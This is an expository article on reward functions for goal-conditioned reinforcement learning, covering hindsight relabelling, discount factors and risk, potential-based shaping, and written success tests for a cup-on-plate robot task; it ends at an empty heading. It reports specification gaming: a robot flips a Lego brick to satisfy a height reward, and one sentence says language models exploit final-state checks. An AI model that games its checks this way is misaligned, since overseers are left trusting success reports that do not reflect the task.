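# Reward functions for goal-conditioned reinforcement learning: success classifiers, language-based rewards and distances

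## Goals, states and rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a goal, such as a target position for an object or a picture of a tidy table, and a single trained agent should be able to achieve many goals. The designer therefore needs a reward function that works for all of them by comparing what happened with the goal and returning a number. Some designers write this function by hand. Others train a model on examples of success, give a written instruction to a network that can process language, or measure how far the agent still is from the goal. Training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour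 the function rewards, even if the designer did not intend it.

### A robot, a cup and a plate

When a robot arm has to put a cup on a plate, the *state* s describes the situation at one moment: the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of the cup and plate. An *action* a is a command to the motors, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. After each action the world changes to a new state s′, which is partly random because the cup may slip. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an *episode* is one attempt from start to finish.

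Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on the step that lands the cup on the plate, which also ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. The robot should find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.98, success 20 steps from now is worth 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, and success 50 steps from now is worth about 0.36. A policy that sets the cup down promptly therefore scores higher than a slower one, even though the reward has no term for speed. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. A reward of −1 on every step forever adds up to −1/(1 − γ), which is −50 when γ = 0.98.

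A *value function* predicts the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A robot with an accurate Q for the best policy need only pick the action with the highest value. That Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = the expected value of r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over the next action a′

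Q-learning is a standard algorithm based on the equation. After each step, it uses the observed reward r and next state s′ to compute the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards it. Over many updates, value spreads backwards from the rewarded step to the steps that led up to it. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that the update works on any recorded step, however the action was chosen.

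In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto answer the question of whether a single number can express a goal with "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". They also hold that a goal should specify what to achieve but not how. They treat the reward computation as part of the environment, outside the agent, because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily.

### Adding the goal

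The reward above fits one task. To train the same arm to put the cup anywhere within reach, the designer makes the goal an input. The survey *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhu and Zhang, 2022) adds three things to the Markov decision process: a space of possible goals, a probability distribution over the goals the agent will face, and a map φ from each state to the goal that state achieves. For the cup, a goal g can be a position in space, and φ(s) is the cup's position in state s. The policy takes s and g as input, the reward becomes r(s, a, g), and the objective is the expected return averaged over goals.

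Each goal picks out a *goal set* S(g), the states that count as achieving it. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, express membership as a success test f, which returns 1 for a state in the goal set and 0 for any other. In their robot tasks a state passes if the object lies within a fixed tolerance ε of the target:

f(s, g) = 1 if ‖φ(s) − g‖ ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

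Because φ keeps only the cup's position, this goal set also includes states where the cup is upside down on the plate, still held by the gripper, or sliding past at speed. A designer who cares about the cup's orientation, grip or speed has to include those conditions in the goal. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) reports that when training steers an agent through a series of such loosely specified goals, the agent can reach one of them in a state from which it cannot complete the rest of the route. This happened with simulated hopping and walking robots. Other goals are sets of trajectories rather than states, such as "Put the cup on the plate without tipping it on the way", which depends on the whole path.

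Agents that take a goal as input predate deep learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented DG-learning, an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is running. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, explains how it works. The algorithm keeps a table of DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps to reach goal g from state s when the agent starts with action a, and uses no reward function. A step from s to s′ carries information about every possible goal, so after each step the algorithm can update the entries for all goals, including those the agent was not pursuing. With these updates, DG-learning needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning to handle changing goals. The drawback is the size of the table, which has an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. A world with four actions and 10,000 states,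 each a possible goal, needs 400 million entries.

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced separate value functions for separate goals with one function V(s, g; θ), where θ is the weights of a neural network. Nearby goals tend to have similar values, as nearby states do, and a network can use both regularities to estimate values for goals it was not trained on. In one experiment, the function was trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and the resulting policy could also reach goals in the fourth. This was easier than learning from experience, because the researchers supplied the correct values for training, which an agent learning from its own attempts would have to estimate.

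### When reward comes only with success

The natural reward for a goal set is binary. A common version, which Andrychowicz and colleagues use, gives 0 on a step that ends in the goal set and −1 on any other. This is 1 less on every step than a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the two rank policies identically when episodes have a fixed length.

An untrained arm moves more or less at random and hardly ever puts a cup on a plate. Until it does, every reward is −1, so the Bellman target for every action in every state is −1 plus 0.98 times the current estimate. The value function converges to −50 everywhere, the only value equal to its own target, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*.

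Andrychowicz and colleagues isolate the difficulty in a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the goal is a particular target row. An episode lasts n steps. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, and one episode can visit at most 41 of them, so an agent may train indefinitely without a single success. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that rewarding the agent for visiting new states does not help, because it already visits varied states and the space is too large to search. In their experiment, a standard deep Q-learning agent solved the problem only up to 13 bits.

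### Hindsight relabelling

Andrychowicz and colleagues propose treating a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

In the cup task, suppose the plate lies 50 cm from the cup's starting point and the tolerance is 2 cm. The arm makes five moves and leaves the cup on the table at 38 cm. The agent stores the attempt with its original rewards. It then replaces the goal with φ of the final state, "cup at 38 cm", recomputes the rewards from the same recorded motion, and stores this version too.

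| Step | Cup position after the step | Reward, goal at 50 cm | Reward, goal at 38 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 20 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 30 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 38 cm | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 38 cm | −1 | 0 |

The right-hand column is still an accurate record. The goal affects which actions the policy picks, but the cup and the table respond to an action in the same way whatever the goal is, so an off-policy algorithm can learn from the altered copy. It learns that the fourth action, taken with the cup at 30 cm, achieves the goal of 38 cm, and later updates pass some of that value back to the third action and the second. These updates don't involve the plate directly, but the goal is an input to the network, so what the network learns about 38 cm also shifts its estimates for 40 and 45 cm. As the arm improves, its attempts end in more varied places, some of them close to plates.

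On the bit-flipping problem, relabelling raised the maximum length that could be solved from 13 bits to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues then tried three tasks on a simulated robot arm: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck to slide it to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The same learning algorithm solved none of them without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it. An attempt counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for the puck. For the lifting task, they started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, though they later found a way to avoid this. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two trials out of five, and in all five after retraining with a centimetre of random noise in the observations.

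In these experiments, the agent performed best when its substitute goals were states from later in the same episode, with four or eight chosen for each recorded step. Using more than eight made performance worse because attempts at the original goals became too small a share of the data.

Hindsight relabelling is in effect a selective version of Kaelbling's all-goals update, and a separate experiment supports the idea of learning about many goals at once. In *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018) built a small grid world with 5,728 possible screen images and treated each image as a goal. An agent that updated its estimates for many goals from each step learned to reach all of them after about 3 million steps. An agent with the same network and number of updates made little progress when it learned only about the goal it was pursuing. Veeriah and colleagues also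 point out that hindsight replay does not apply to most Atari games, because the objective is a high score and there is no goal state to replace.

The method also limits the choice of reward, because the agent must be able to compute the reward for any goal, even long after the attempt is over. The algorithm assumes a function r(s, a, g) that it can call at any time. The Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, a standard interface for simulated robot tasks, requires every environment to provide a function that takes an achieved goal and a desired goal and returns the reward. For the original goal, the result must match the reward the agent received during the episode. A position test meets this requirement, but a person who watches each attempt and presses a button when the cup is on the plate does not, since nobody will watch the same recording again for every substitute goal. A model trained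 only to recognise cups on plates also fails unless it accepts the goal as a second input. If goals are expressed in words, the agent also needs a way to get from states to sentences. To relabel the failed attempt above, for example, it needs a sentence that is true of the last state, such as "the cup is on the table".

Relabelling remains standard practice, and all the methods that Serris and colleagues compared in 2026 are built on it. *ACDC* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing which past attempts a robot should learn from, still uses the reward of 0 within a tolerance of the goal and −1 outside it.

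### An indicator or a distance

Two basic forms of goal-conditioned reward recur throughout the field. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set them next to each other, as do Liu and colleagues:

| Form | Reward | Over the five steps above, with the plate at 50 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 if s′ is in S(g), otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Negative distance | −d(φ(s′), g) | −40, −30, −20, −12, −12 |

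The negative distance gives the arm feedback on its progress from the first move. But the designer has to choose a distance d, which ranks states that the indicator treats as equal. Outside the goal set, a cup 12 cm from the plate scores better than one 40 cm away, even if a wall stands in between. Inside the goal set, a cup 1 cm off centre scores below a centred one, though the person who wants the cup on the plate may not care. Liu and colleagues warn that a distance reward can also trap an agent when the only route to the goal first leads away from it. Denser feedback does not always make learning easier. The simple distance rewards that Andrychowicz and colleagues tried did worse than their binary reward.

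In robotics the two forms are closely related, because the usual indicator tests whether a distance is below a threshold. When the goal is something other than a position, their requirements differ. The indicator requires only a way to decide whether a state belongs to the goal set. A programmer can write that test, or a *success classifier*, a model trained on examples, can estimate the answer. A distance requires that the current state and the goal be comparable. Yu and colleagues give a more general version, in which one function maps the state and another maps the goal into a shared space where the two can be subtracted.

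The form in which the designer states the goal limits which of these options are available. A goal given as a full state or a few coordinates allows both a simple test and a simple distance. An image, such as a photograph of a cup on a plate, is easier to supply but harder to compare. In the grid world of Veeriah and colleagues, the agent succeeded when its screen matched the goal image exactly. A real camera almost never produces the same picture twice, so robots that work from images usually compare *embeddings*, the vectors a network uses to represent pictures. A set of example images, unlike a single photograph, can show what may vary between successes, such as the colour of the cup or the angle of its handle. An instruction in words leaves even more open. "Put the cup on a plate" covers any cup and any plate, and the reward function has to determine which states satisfy it.

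## When does maximising a reward achieve the goal?

Even if the designer knows exactly which states count as success and can test for them without error, the best policy under the reward may be the wrong one. This is because the reward also determines how much risk the agent should take to save time and what it should do after it succeeds.

Take the robot arm again, with the plate now on a second table across a gap. The arm can carry the cup round the gap, a safe route that takes 20 steps and always works. It can also swing the cup straight across, a risky route that takes 5 steps and works with probability 0.8. Otherwise the cup drops into the gap on the fifth step, and the arm has no way to get it back. Which route is better depends on what "achieve the goal" means, and people often run four meanings together:

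| Objective | What counts | The two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal set once | The cup is on the plate at some moment | Both can do it |
| Stay in it | The cup is on the plate and remains there | Depends on what happens after arrival |
| Reach it soonest | Few steps before arrival | Risky: 5 steps against 20, when it works |
| Reach it with the highest probability | A large share of attempts succeed | Safe: 1 against 0.8 |

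Speed and the probability of reaching the goal conflict here because the actions have uncertain outcomes. If every outcome were certain, the shortest route would also reach the goal every time.

### Agreement between a reward and a goal

In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary*, Purves, Liò and Cangea (2022) propose that a reward function should *agree* with a success test, meaning that for every goal, the actions that maximise the discounted return are exactly those that achieve the goal in the fewest steps. They consider it easy to see that the usual reward of 0 for success and −1 otherwise agrees with the test in any environment. This is true when actions have deterministic outcomes, because each step of delay lowers the return. It is unclear how the definition applies to the cup problem, where the risky route takes the fewest steps when it works but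 one time in five never reaches the goal.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines when a reward matches an objective, including when outcomes are random. The designer first names an objective, such as the probability of reaching the goal set. Translating that objective into a reward preserves optimality if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the objective, whatever the transition probabilities are. The definition covers all transition probabilities because the designer rarely knows them in advance. Whoever writes the reward for the arm, for example, may not know whether the swing works 80% or 95% of the time. A reward that preserves optimality for reaching the goal as soon as possible may not preserve it for reaching the goal with the highest probability.

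### The discount factor puts a price on risk

Let the arm receive a reward of 1 when the cup reaches the plate, which ends the episode. If an arrival at step T is worth γᵀ and a dropped cup is worth 0, the two routes compare as follows:

| Discount factor γ | Safe route, γ²⁰ | Risky route, 0.8γ⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.619 |
| 0.98 | 0.668 | 0.723 |
| 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.761 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

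The safe route has the higher expected return when γ¹⁵ > 0.8, which requires a discount factor above about 0.985. With the value of 0.98 from the earlier examples, an agent that maximises expected return takes the risky route.

Discounting has the same effect on these values as a 1 − γ chance of the task being cancelled at each step. With γ = 0.95, the agent acts as if it faced a 5% risk of cancellation per step, so it hurries. If the real robot faces no such risk, the discount factor misrepresents the task. The effect of a given discount factor also depends on the length of a step. If an engineer makes the arm choose actions twice as often, the routes take 40 and 10 steps and the threshold rises to about 0.993. With γ = 0.99, the agent now chooses the risky route, because its value is 0.724 and the other route's is 0.669.

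With γ = 1, the return no longer depends on how quickly the agent reaches the goal. *A Value Function Space Approach for Hierarchical Planning* (2024) includes a theorem that with this reward and no discounting, the optimal value of a state is the probability of reaching the goal from it. If the episode has a time limit, the expected return is the probability of success within the limit, which is the objective in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017).

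With any discount factor below 1, maximising the discounted reward does not always maximise the probability of reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, a swing that works 90% of the time is worth 0.856, more than the safe route. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one that depends on what has happened so far, can guarantee that maximising it maximises the probability of reaching a goal set under all transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that the long-run average reward per step can. But an average over an endless run ignores any finite delay, so an arm that takes a million steps to deliver the cup scores as well as one that takes 20.

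Giving up the discount also weakens the guarantees available for learning algorithms. With discounted rewards, some algorithms are guaranteed, with high probability, to produce a clearly inferior policy only a limited number of times, where the limit depends on the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee when the objective is the probability of reaching a goal. A one-in-a-million chance per step of dropping the cup barely affects a discounted return, but it can determine whether an endless run succeeds, and a learner may need millions of steps to detect it.

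A discount factor below 1 does not ensure speed in practice either. In *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Akella (2023) trained a simulated car to drive to a target position. With a sparse reward for arrival, a standard algorithm succeeded in 80% of attempts and its episodes averaged 59 steps. With a dense reward for progress, the same algorithm succeeded every time and averaged 20 steps, close to the 18.5 of a planner that knew the car's dynamics. Akella's explanation is that the discount factor alone gave the car too little incentive to arrive quickly.

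### Charging for time

A cost of 1 for each step until arrival penalises delay directly. Without discounting, the expected return is minus the expected number of steps to the goal, as in *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2024). If there is no time limit, that number is infinite for the risky route, because a dropped cup never arrives. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) point out in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* that when every policy has some chance of ending in such a dead end, they may all have infinite expected cost, in which case the criterion cannot be used to rank them.

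An episode limit of H steps makes the cost finite. The safe route costs 20, provided the limit leaves time for it. The risky route costs

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × H = 4 + 0.2H

so it wins whenever H is below 80. It costs 14 with a limit of 50 steps and 24 with a limit of 100. A designer may choose the limit to save computing time, but under this reward the limit is also the price of a dropped cup.

Discounting also caps the total penalty for a cup that never arrives. Without a time limit, that penalty is 1/(1 − γ), while the penalty for a cup that arrives at step T is (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). The discounted step penalty therefore ranks the routes exactly as the arrival reward does, and the threshold is again 0.985. Akella analyses a smaller version, with a choice between a one-step gamble and a two-step route that always succeeds. The gamble is worse when its probability of success is below γ, and the loss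 from taking it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. An estimate of travel time that ignores failed attempts does not include this loss, since it gives 5 steps for the arm's risky route.

Kolobov and colleagues describe two ways to make the penalty for failure explicit. One is to assign a penalty D to reaching a dead end. Their example is someone who remembers, on the day, that they have an expensive ticket for a concert in another city. A private jet would almost certainly get them there in time, but missing the concert would cost them only the price of the ticket, so it makes sense to take a cheap flight with a risky connection. For the arm, if a drop ends the episode and adds D to the five steps, the risky route has an expected total of 5 + 0.2D, and the safe route is better once D exceeds 75.

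The alternative suits cases where no saving in cost justifies a higher risk of failure, such as a climb of Everest where failure can mean death. The agent first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, then picks the policy with the lowest cost among those that achieve this maximum. A large enough penalty D gives the same result. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) shows that putting probability first may leave no optimal policy if costs are discounted. If waiting costs nothing and the final move costs 1, each step of delay lowers the discounted cost of that move, but an agent that waits forever never reaches the goal.

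### Where the episode ends

The threshold of 80 steps applies only if an arm that drops the cup keeps losing reward until the step limit. If a drop ends the episode without a penalty, the risky route earns −5 whether or not it works, which is better than the safe route at any limit. An arm that could throw the cup into the gap on its first step would do even better, earning −1. Under the arrival reward, ending the episode after a drop is harmless, because a dropped cup earns 0 either way. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking robots, lists the termination rule among the factors that shape the final policy and notes that researchers often don't document it.

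Ending the episode on success removes any reason to stay in the goal set. Suppose a third route slides the cup across the plate, so that it always touches the plate on step 5 and then falls off the far side. If the episode ends on arrival, this is the best route at γ = 0.99, with a value of 0.951. If the episode instead continues indefinitely, with a reward of 1 for every step the cup is on the plate, the slide's value is still 0.951, but the safe route's is 81.8 and the risky route's is 76.1, provided the cup stays where the arm puts it. The return now measures discounted *occupancy*, the time the agent spends in the goal set, and some methods build their rewards from this quantity. Rewarding each new arrival in an episode that continues would be a mistake, since the arm could keep lifting the cup and putting it back to collect more reward.

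*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes time limits that are part of the task from those used only to give the agent varied experience in training. If the cup must be on the plate within 30 steps, the limit is part of the task, and the agent needs to know how much time is left, because after 15 wasted steps only the risky route is fast enough. In one of the paper's test problems, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars can wait or overtake at the risk of a collision. An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to adjust its risk-taking accordingly, while agents without that input learned various worse strategies.

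If the time limit exists only for training, the algorithm should include the last state's estimated future value in the target, as on any other step. Take the discounted step cost with γ = 0.99 and training episodes of 50 steps. The total is 18.2 for the safe route and 23.9 for the risky one, because a lost cup keeps adding to the total forever. An algorithm that stops counting at step 50 calculates only 11.8 for the risky route, so it learns to swing. Pardo and colleagues used the correction to train a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

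Even with a perfect test for "cup on plate", changing the discount factor, the time limit or the termination rule can change which route is best. All three are therefore part of the goal specification, even though they are often stored in a configuration file with the training settings.

### Potential-based shaping

The arrival reward and the step penalty are both sparse. *Reward shaping* adds rewards for intermediate steps, such as moving the cup closer to the plate. A badly chosen bonus can change which policy is best. If the arm gets a bonus each time it moves the cup towards the plate and no penalty for moving it away, it can collect bonuses forever by moving the cup back and forth.

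Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising each state is, and adds the following to the reward for a step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They prove that adding this bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also prove that, without further knowledge of the transitions and the original rewards, no other bonus on transitions between states can guarantee this.

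The guarantee holds because the potential of every state along the way enters the return twice, with opposite signs. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

and over n steps to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. In an endless task the other term shrinks to nothing, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Single steps around a loop may still earn positive bonuses, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but no policy can raise its discounted return by looping.

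For the arm, let Φ be −1 at the start and rise to 0 at the plate. If dropping the cup ends the episode, Φ is 0 there too. Shaping then adds exactly 1 to the value of every route, so the values at γ = 0.99 become 1.818 and 1.761. At γ = 0.98 the risky route still has the higher value, so shaping does not fix a reward that does not match the goal. The potential can also depend on the goal, because the goal stays fixed during an episode, but after hindsight relabelling the agent must recompute the bonuses for the substitute goal.

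When episodes end, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the zero-reward end state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to 0 at whichever state ends the episode prevents this. That includes the state in which time runs out, if the time limit is part of the task. If the limit is only used for training, the state keeps its potential, and the estimate of future value cancels it.

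The remedy has the drawback that, when only reaching the goal is rewarded, all episodes of the same kind that miss it receive the same total reward, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points this out and uses a form of shaping that keeps nonzero potentials at the ends of episodes.

The theorem concerns which policy is best, and an agent may still fail to find that policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, ran 160 training runs in small grid worlds where a wall or a line of lava has a single opening and agents see only nearby cells. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so its potential is 0. The potentials elsewhere were negative, so that step earned an immediate bonus. With a potential based on straight-line distance, the bonus was about 0.5 halfway along the route, compared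 with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Death and success bring the same total bonus over an episode, but in the first 500,000 steps, agents trained with shaping died in 53% of episodes, compared with 23% without it.

A potential based on the shortest path around the lava raised early deaths less, to 29%. It also raised the success rate averaged over training to 0.84, compared with 0.56 without shaping and 0.45 with straight-line distance. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead used a bonus that rewarded approach and ignored retreat, none of 20 agents learned the task. In the world with a wall, 3 of 10 agents with a narrower view got stuck in loops and never learned with the shortest-path potential, while all ten learned without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the formula gave agents a small reward for standing still far from the goal. They shifted the potential to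 penalise standing still, but 2 of 10 agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

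## Written tests for whether a state meets the goal

The examples so far assumed a test that recognises a cup on a plate. The most direct way to get such a test is to write it as a rule. The usual rule in robotics gives a reward of 0 if ‖φ(s′) − g‖ ≤ ε and −1 otherwise, where φ(s′) is the goal that the new state achieves and ε is the tolerance. The goal g changes between episodes while φ and ε stay fixed, so the designer's choice of φ and ε determines what counts as reaching each goal.

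### The map and the tolerance

The Fetch tasks, a set of simulated robot-arm problems that the Farama Foundation maintains, use this rule with a tolerance of 5 cm. The goal in each task is a point in space, and φ determines what has to reach it. φ returns the gripper's position in the reaching task and an object's position in the pushing, sliding and lifting tasks.

The block in the pushing task is itself 5 cm wide, so it can pass the test while only touching the edge of the square it should cover. In the lifting task, a target 4 cm above the block's resting height requires no lifting, because a block on the table directly below the target is already close enough to pass.

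A wider tolerance makes a task easier to learn because an untrained arm is more likely to succeed by chance. For a target in the air, the accepted positions fill a sphere whose radius is the tolerance. Andrychowicz and colleagues allowed 7 cm for their box, which gives a sphere with 2.7 times the volume of one with a 5 cm radius, so the success rate under one tolerance is a poor predictor of the rate under the other.

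Adding conditions to φ can have unintended effects because they all share the tolerance ε. Suppose a designer wants the cup upright and adds its tilt, in radians, to its position in metres. With ε = 0.05, a cup in exactly the right place fails if it leans by more than 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. A cup 4 cm off target can lean by only 1.7 degrees. If the designer records the tilt in degrees instead, the limit for a cup in exactly the right place drops to 0.05 degrees. Separate tolerances for position and tilt avoid the problem.

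In *Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning*, Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2022) trained a simulated arm to put an object in a drawer. Each goal combines the gripper's position with a yes-or-no value for whether it holds the object. If the program stores that value as 0 or 1 and positions in metres, a wrong value counts as much as a one-metre position error, so holding the object is a strict requirement, however accurate the position.

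### Relations between objects

Where the cup must go in "put the cup on the plate" depends on where the plate is. If the arm nudges the plate 10 cm to the left, a goal written in fixed coordinates now refers to a bare patch of table. Many simulated benchmarks therefore write goals as *predicates*, statements about the state that are either true or false. In LIBERO, a benchmark of household tasks for robot arms, a goal can be a relation such as On(bowl, plate), or several conditions that must all hold.

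*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. According to the survey, the LIBERO benchmark evaluates the predicate while the episode runs and reports the share of episodes that satisfy it. CALVIN gives the robot five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes in order. Other benchmarks split a long task into stages and give partial credit to a robot that finishes only some of them.

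A relation still depends on numbers someone must choose. A programmer might define On(cup, plate) as true when the cup touches the plate, the cup's centre is higher than the plate's, and the two centres are less than 8 cm apart horizontally. The 8 cm is a tolerance like ε, but readers of the benchmark's results see only the word "on".

### Trying the test on chosen cases

Anyone who can read the code can work out what a written test accepts without training an agent. A designer can also set up states in the simulator and check whether the test accepts them. The table shows the results for three tests of the cup task. The position test measures the distance from where the cup's centre would be if it were placed correctly, and the relation test is the definition of On above.

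| Final state | Position within 5 cm | On(cup, plate) | On(cup, plate), upright and released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright in the middle of the plate, released | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Upside down in the middle of the plate, released | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| In the gripper, 4 cm above the plate | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Upright on the plate, 6 cm off centre, released | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Upright in the middle of a plate that the arm has cracked | Pass | Pass | Pass |

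A written test always gives the same result for the same state, so two laboratories that run it on the same recording will agree. It also takes almost no compute. MimicGen, a system that produces training data for robots, adapts a few human demonstrations to thousands of new object positions and keeps only the attempts that pass the test. Other researchers use the same test as the reward in training.

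Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Wan and colleagues point out that an error in a predicate affects every result that depends on it, including the ranking of policies. They also find that benchmarks report the check's error rate far less often than the policies' success rate.

### Access to the true state

All three tests need the positions of the cup and plate. A simulator can report them exactly, but a real robot has to estimate them from cameras or other sensors. For this reason, Wan and colleagues say that goal predicates are confined to simulation, and that on physical robots a pretrained model that interprets images usually checks whether the goal is met.

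A written test becomes less reliable on a real robot as measurement error grows. Suppose the estimated position of the cup can be wrong by up to 2 cm in any direction and the tolerance is 5 cm. A cup within 3 cm of the target always passes, and one more than 7 cm away always fails. Between those distances, the result depends on the error, so the same cup in the same place may pass once and fail the next time. With a tolerance of 2 cm, only a cup exactly on the target would be certain to pass.

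The designer can reduce false positives by tightening the threshold. If the robot accepts only estimates within 3 cm, every cup that passes is within 5 cm, but some cups that meet the goal fail. If the error is larger than the tolerance, no threshold on the estimate can guarantee that a passing cup is close enough.

### Conditions the author left out

All three tests in the table accept the cracked plate because none requires the plate to be intact. The designer may have thought this condition too obvious to write down, but an agent in training has no access to unwritten conditions.

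*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known example. A simulated robot arm had to stack one Lego brick on another, and one version of the reward depended on the height of the first brick's underside. Lifting the brick onto the other one raises its underside, but so does turning it upside down on the table, which is what the robot learned to do.

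If the two bricks are equally tall, the underside of a correctly stacked brick is one brick-height above the table. A flipped brick has its underside on top, which is also at least one brick-height above the table, so the height of the underside does not distinguish the two outcomes. Flipping a brick is also much easier than picking it up and placing it precisely. A yes-or-no test with a threshold on the same height would have had the same flaw. The designer could rule out the flip by requiring the brick to be the right way up and in contact with the other brick.

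Testing the reward on a flipped brick would have exposed the problem before training, but only if the designer had thought of that case. The person who wrote the rule usually writes the test cases too, and may overlook the same states in both. Training, however, tries a vast number of behaviours and reinforces any that score well.

Wan and colleagues point out that a run can exactly satisfy a predicate that checks only the final state and still fail the task, and that training then pushes the policy towards such runs. They cite a demonstration with language models solving reasoning problems, but know of none yet for robot policies trained on this kind of check. The Lego case is similar, but there the robot exploited a height reward rather than a final-state predicate.

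### When success states differ in use

A state that passes the test may be acceptable in itself but useless for reaching the next goal. *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (Chenu, Serris and colleagues, 2022) divides the goal set into *valid* success states, from which the agent can reach its next goal, and *invalid* ones, from which it cannot.

One example is a car in a maze. The car's state consists of its position and heading, but its goals are positions only. It can reach the first goal while facing a wall, too close to turn before it crashes. Another example is a humanoid robot that has to stand up by moving its torso through a series of positions. It can reach one by jumping and then be unable to reach the next.

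If the episode ends at the first goal, the reward gives the car no reason to care about its heading. Suppose the car can arrive facing the wall at step 8, or take a wider turn and arrive facing the opening at step 12. From there, the second goal is another 10 steps away. With a reward of 1 for each goal and γ = 0.98, the values are:

| Route to the first goal | Episode ends at the first goal | Episode continues to the second goal |
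|---|---|---|
| Fast, facing the wall | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| Slower, facing the opening | 0.785 | 1.426 |

Chenu and colleagues therefore let the episode continue. When the agent reaches goal number i and enters state s′, the learning target is

1 + γV(s′, i + 1)

where V(s′, i + 1) is the estimated value of pursuing the next goal from there. Both kinds of success state earn the 1, but only valid ones lead to further reward. After enough training, their estimated values are higher, and the agent learns to arrive in a useful state without anyone listing the acceptable headings.

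The network also needs the agent's position in the sequence, the index i, as an input because of hindsight relabelling. Two attempts at different goals may contain the same step, and relabelling can give both copies of that step the same substitute goal. The goals that come next still differ, so the copies produce different targets. Without i, the network would have to fit both targets with a single value.

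The method needs a sequence of goals, which Chenu and colleagues extract from one demonstration. With this method, a simulated humanoid learned to stand up and to walk, and a simulated two-legged robot called Cassie learned to run.

Whether a state counts as valid can change during training. In the earlier drawer experiment, an agent that reached one goal immediately started on the next from wherever it was. It therefore practised from states that were not in the demonstration, and some states that had been dead ends became usable. Practice can't help a car that is about to hit a wall, but an arm may learn to work with an awkward grip. A test written before training can check the grip, but not whether the agent will later learn to work with it.

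### Checking a database instead of a scene

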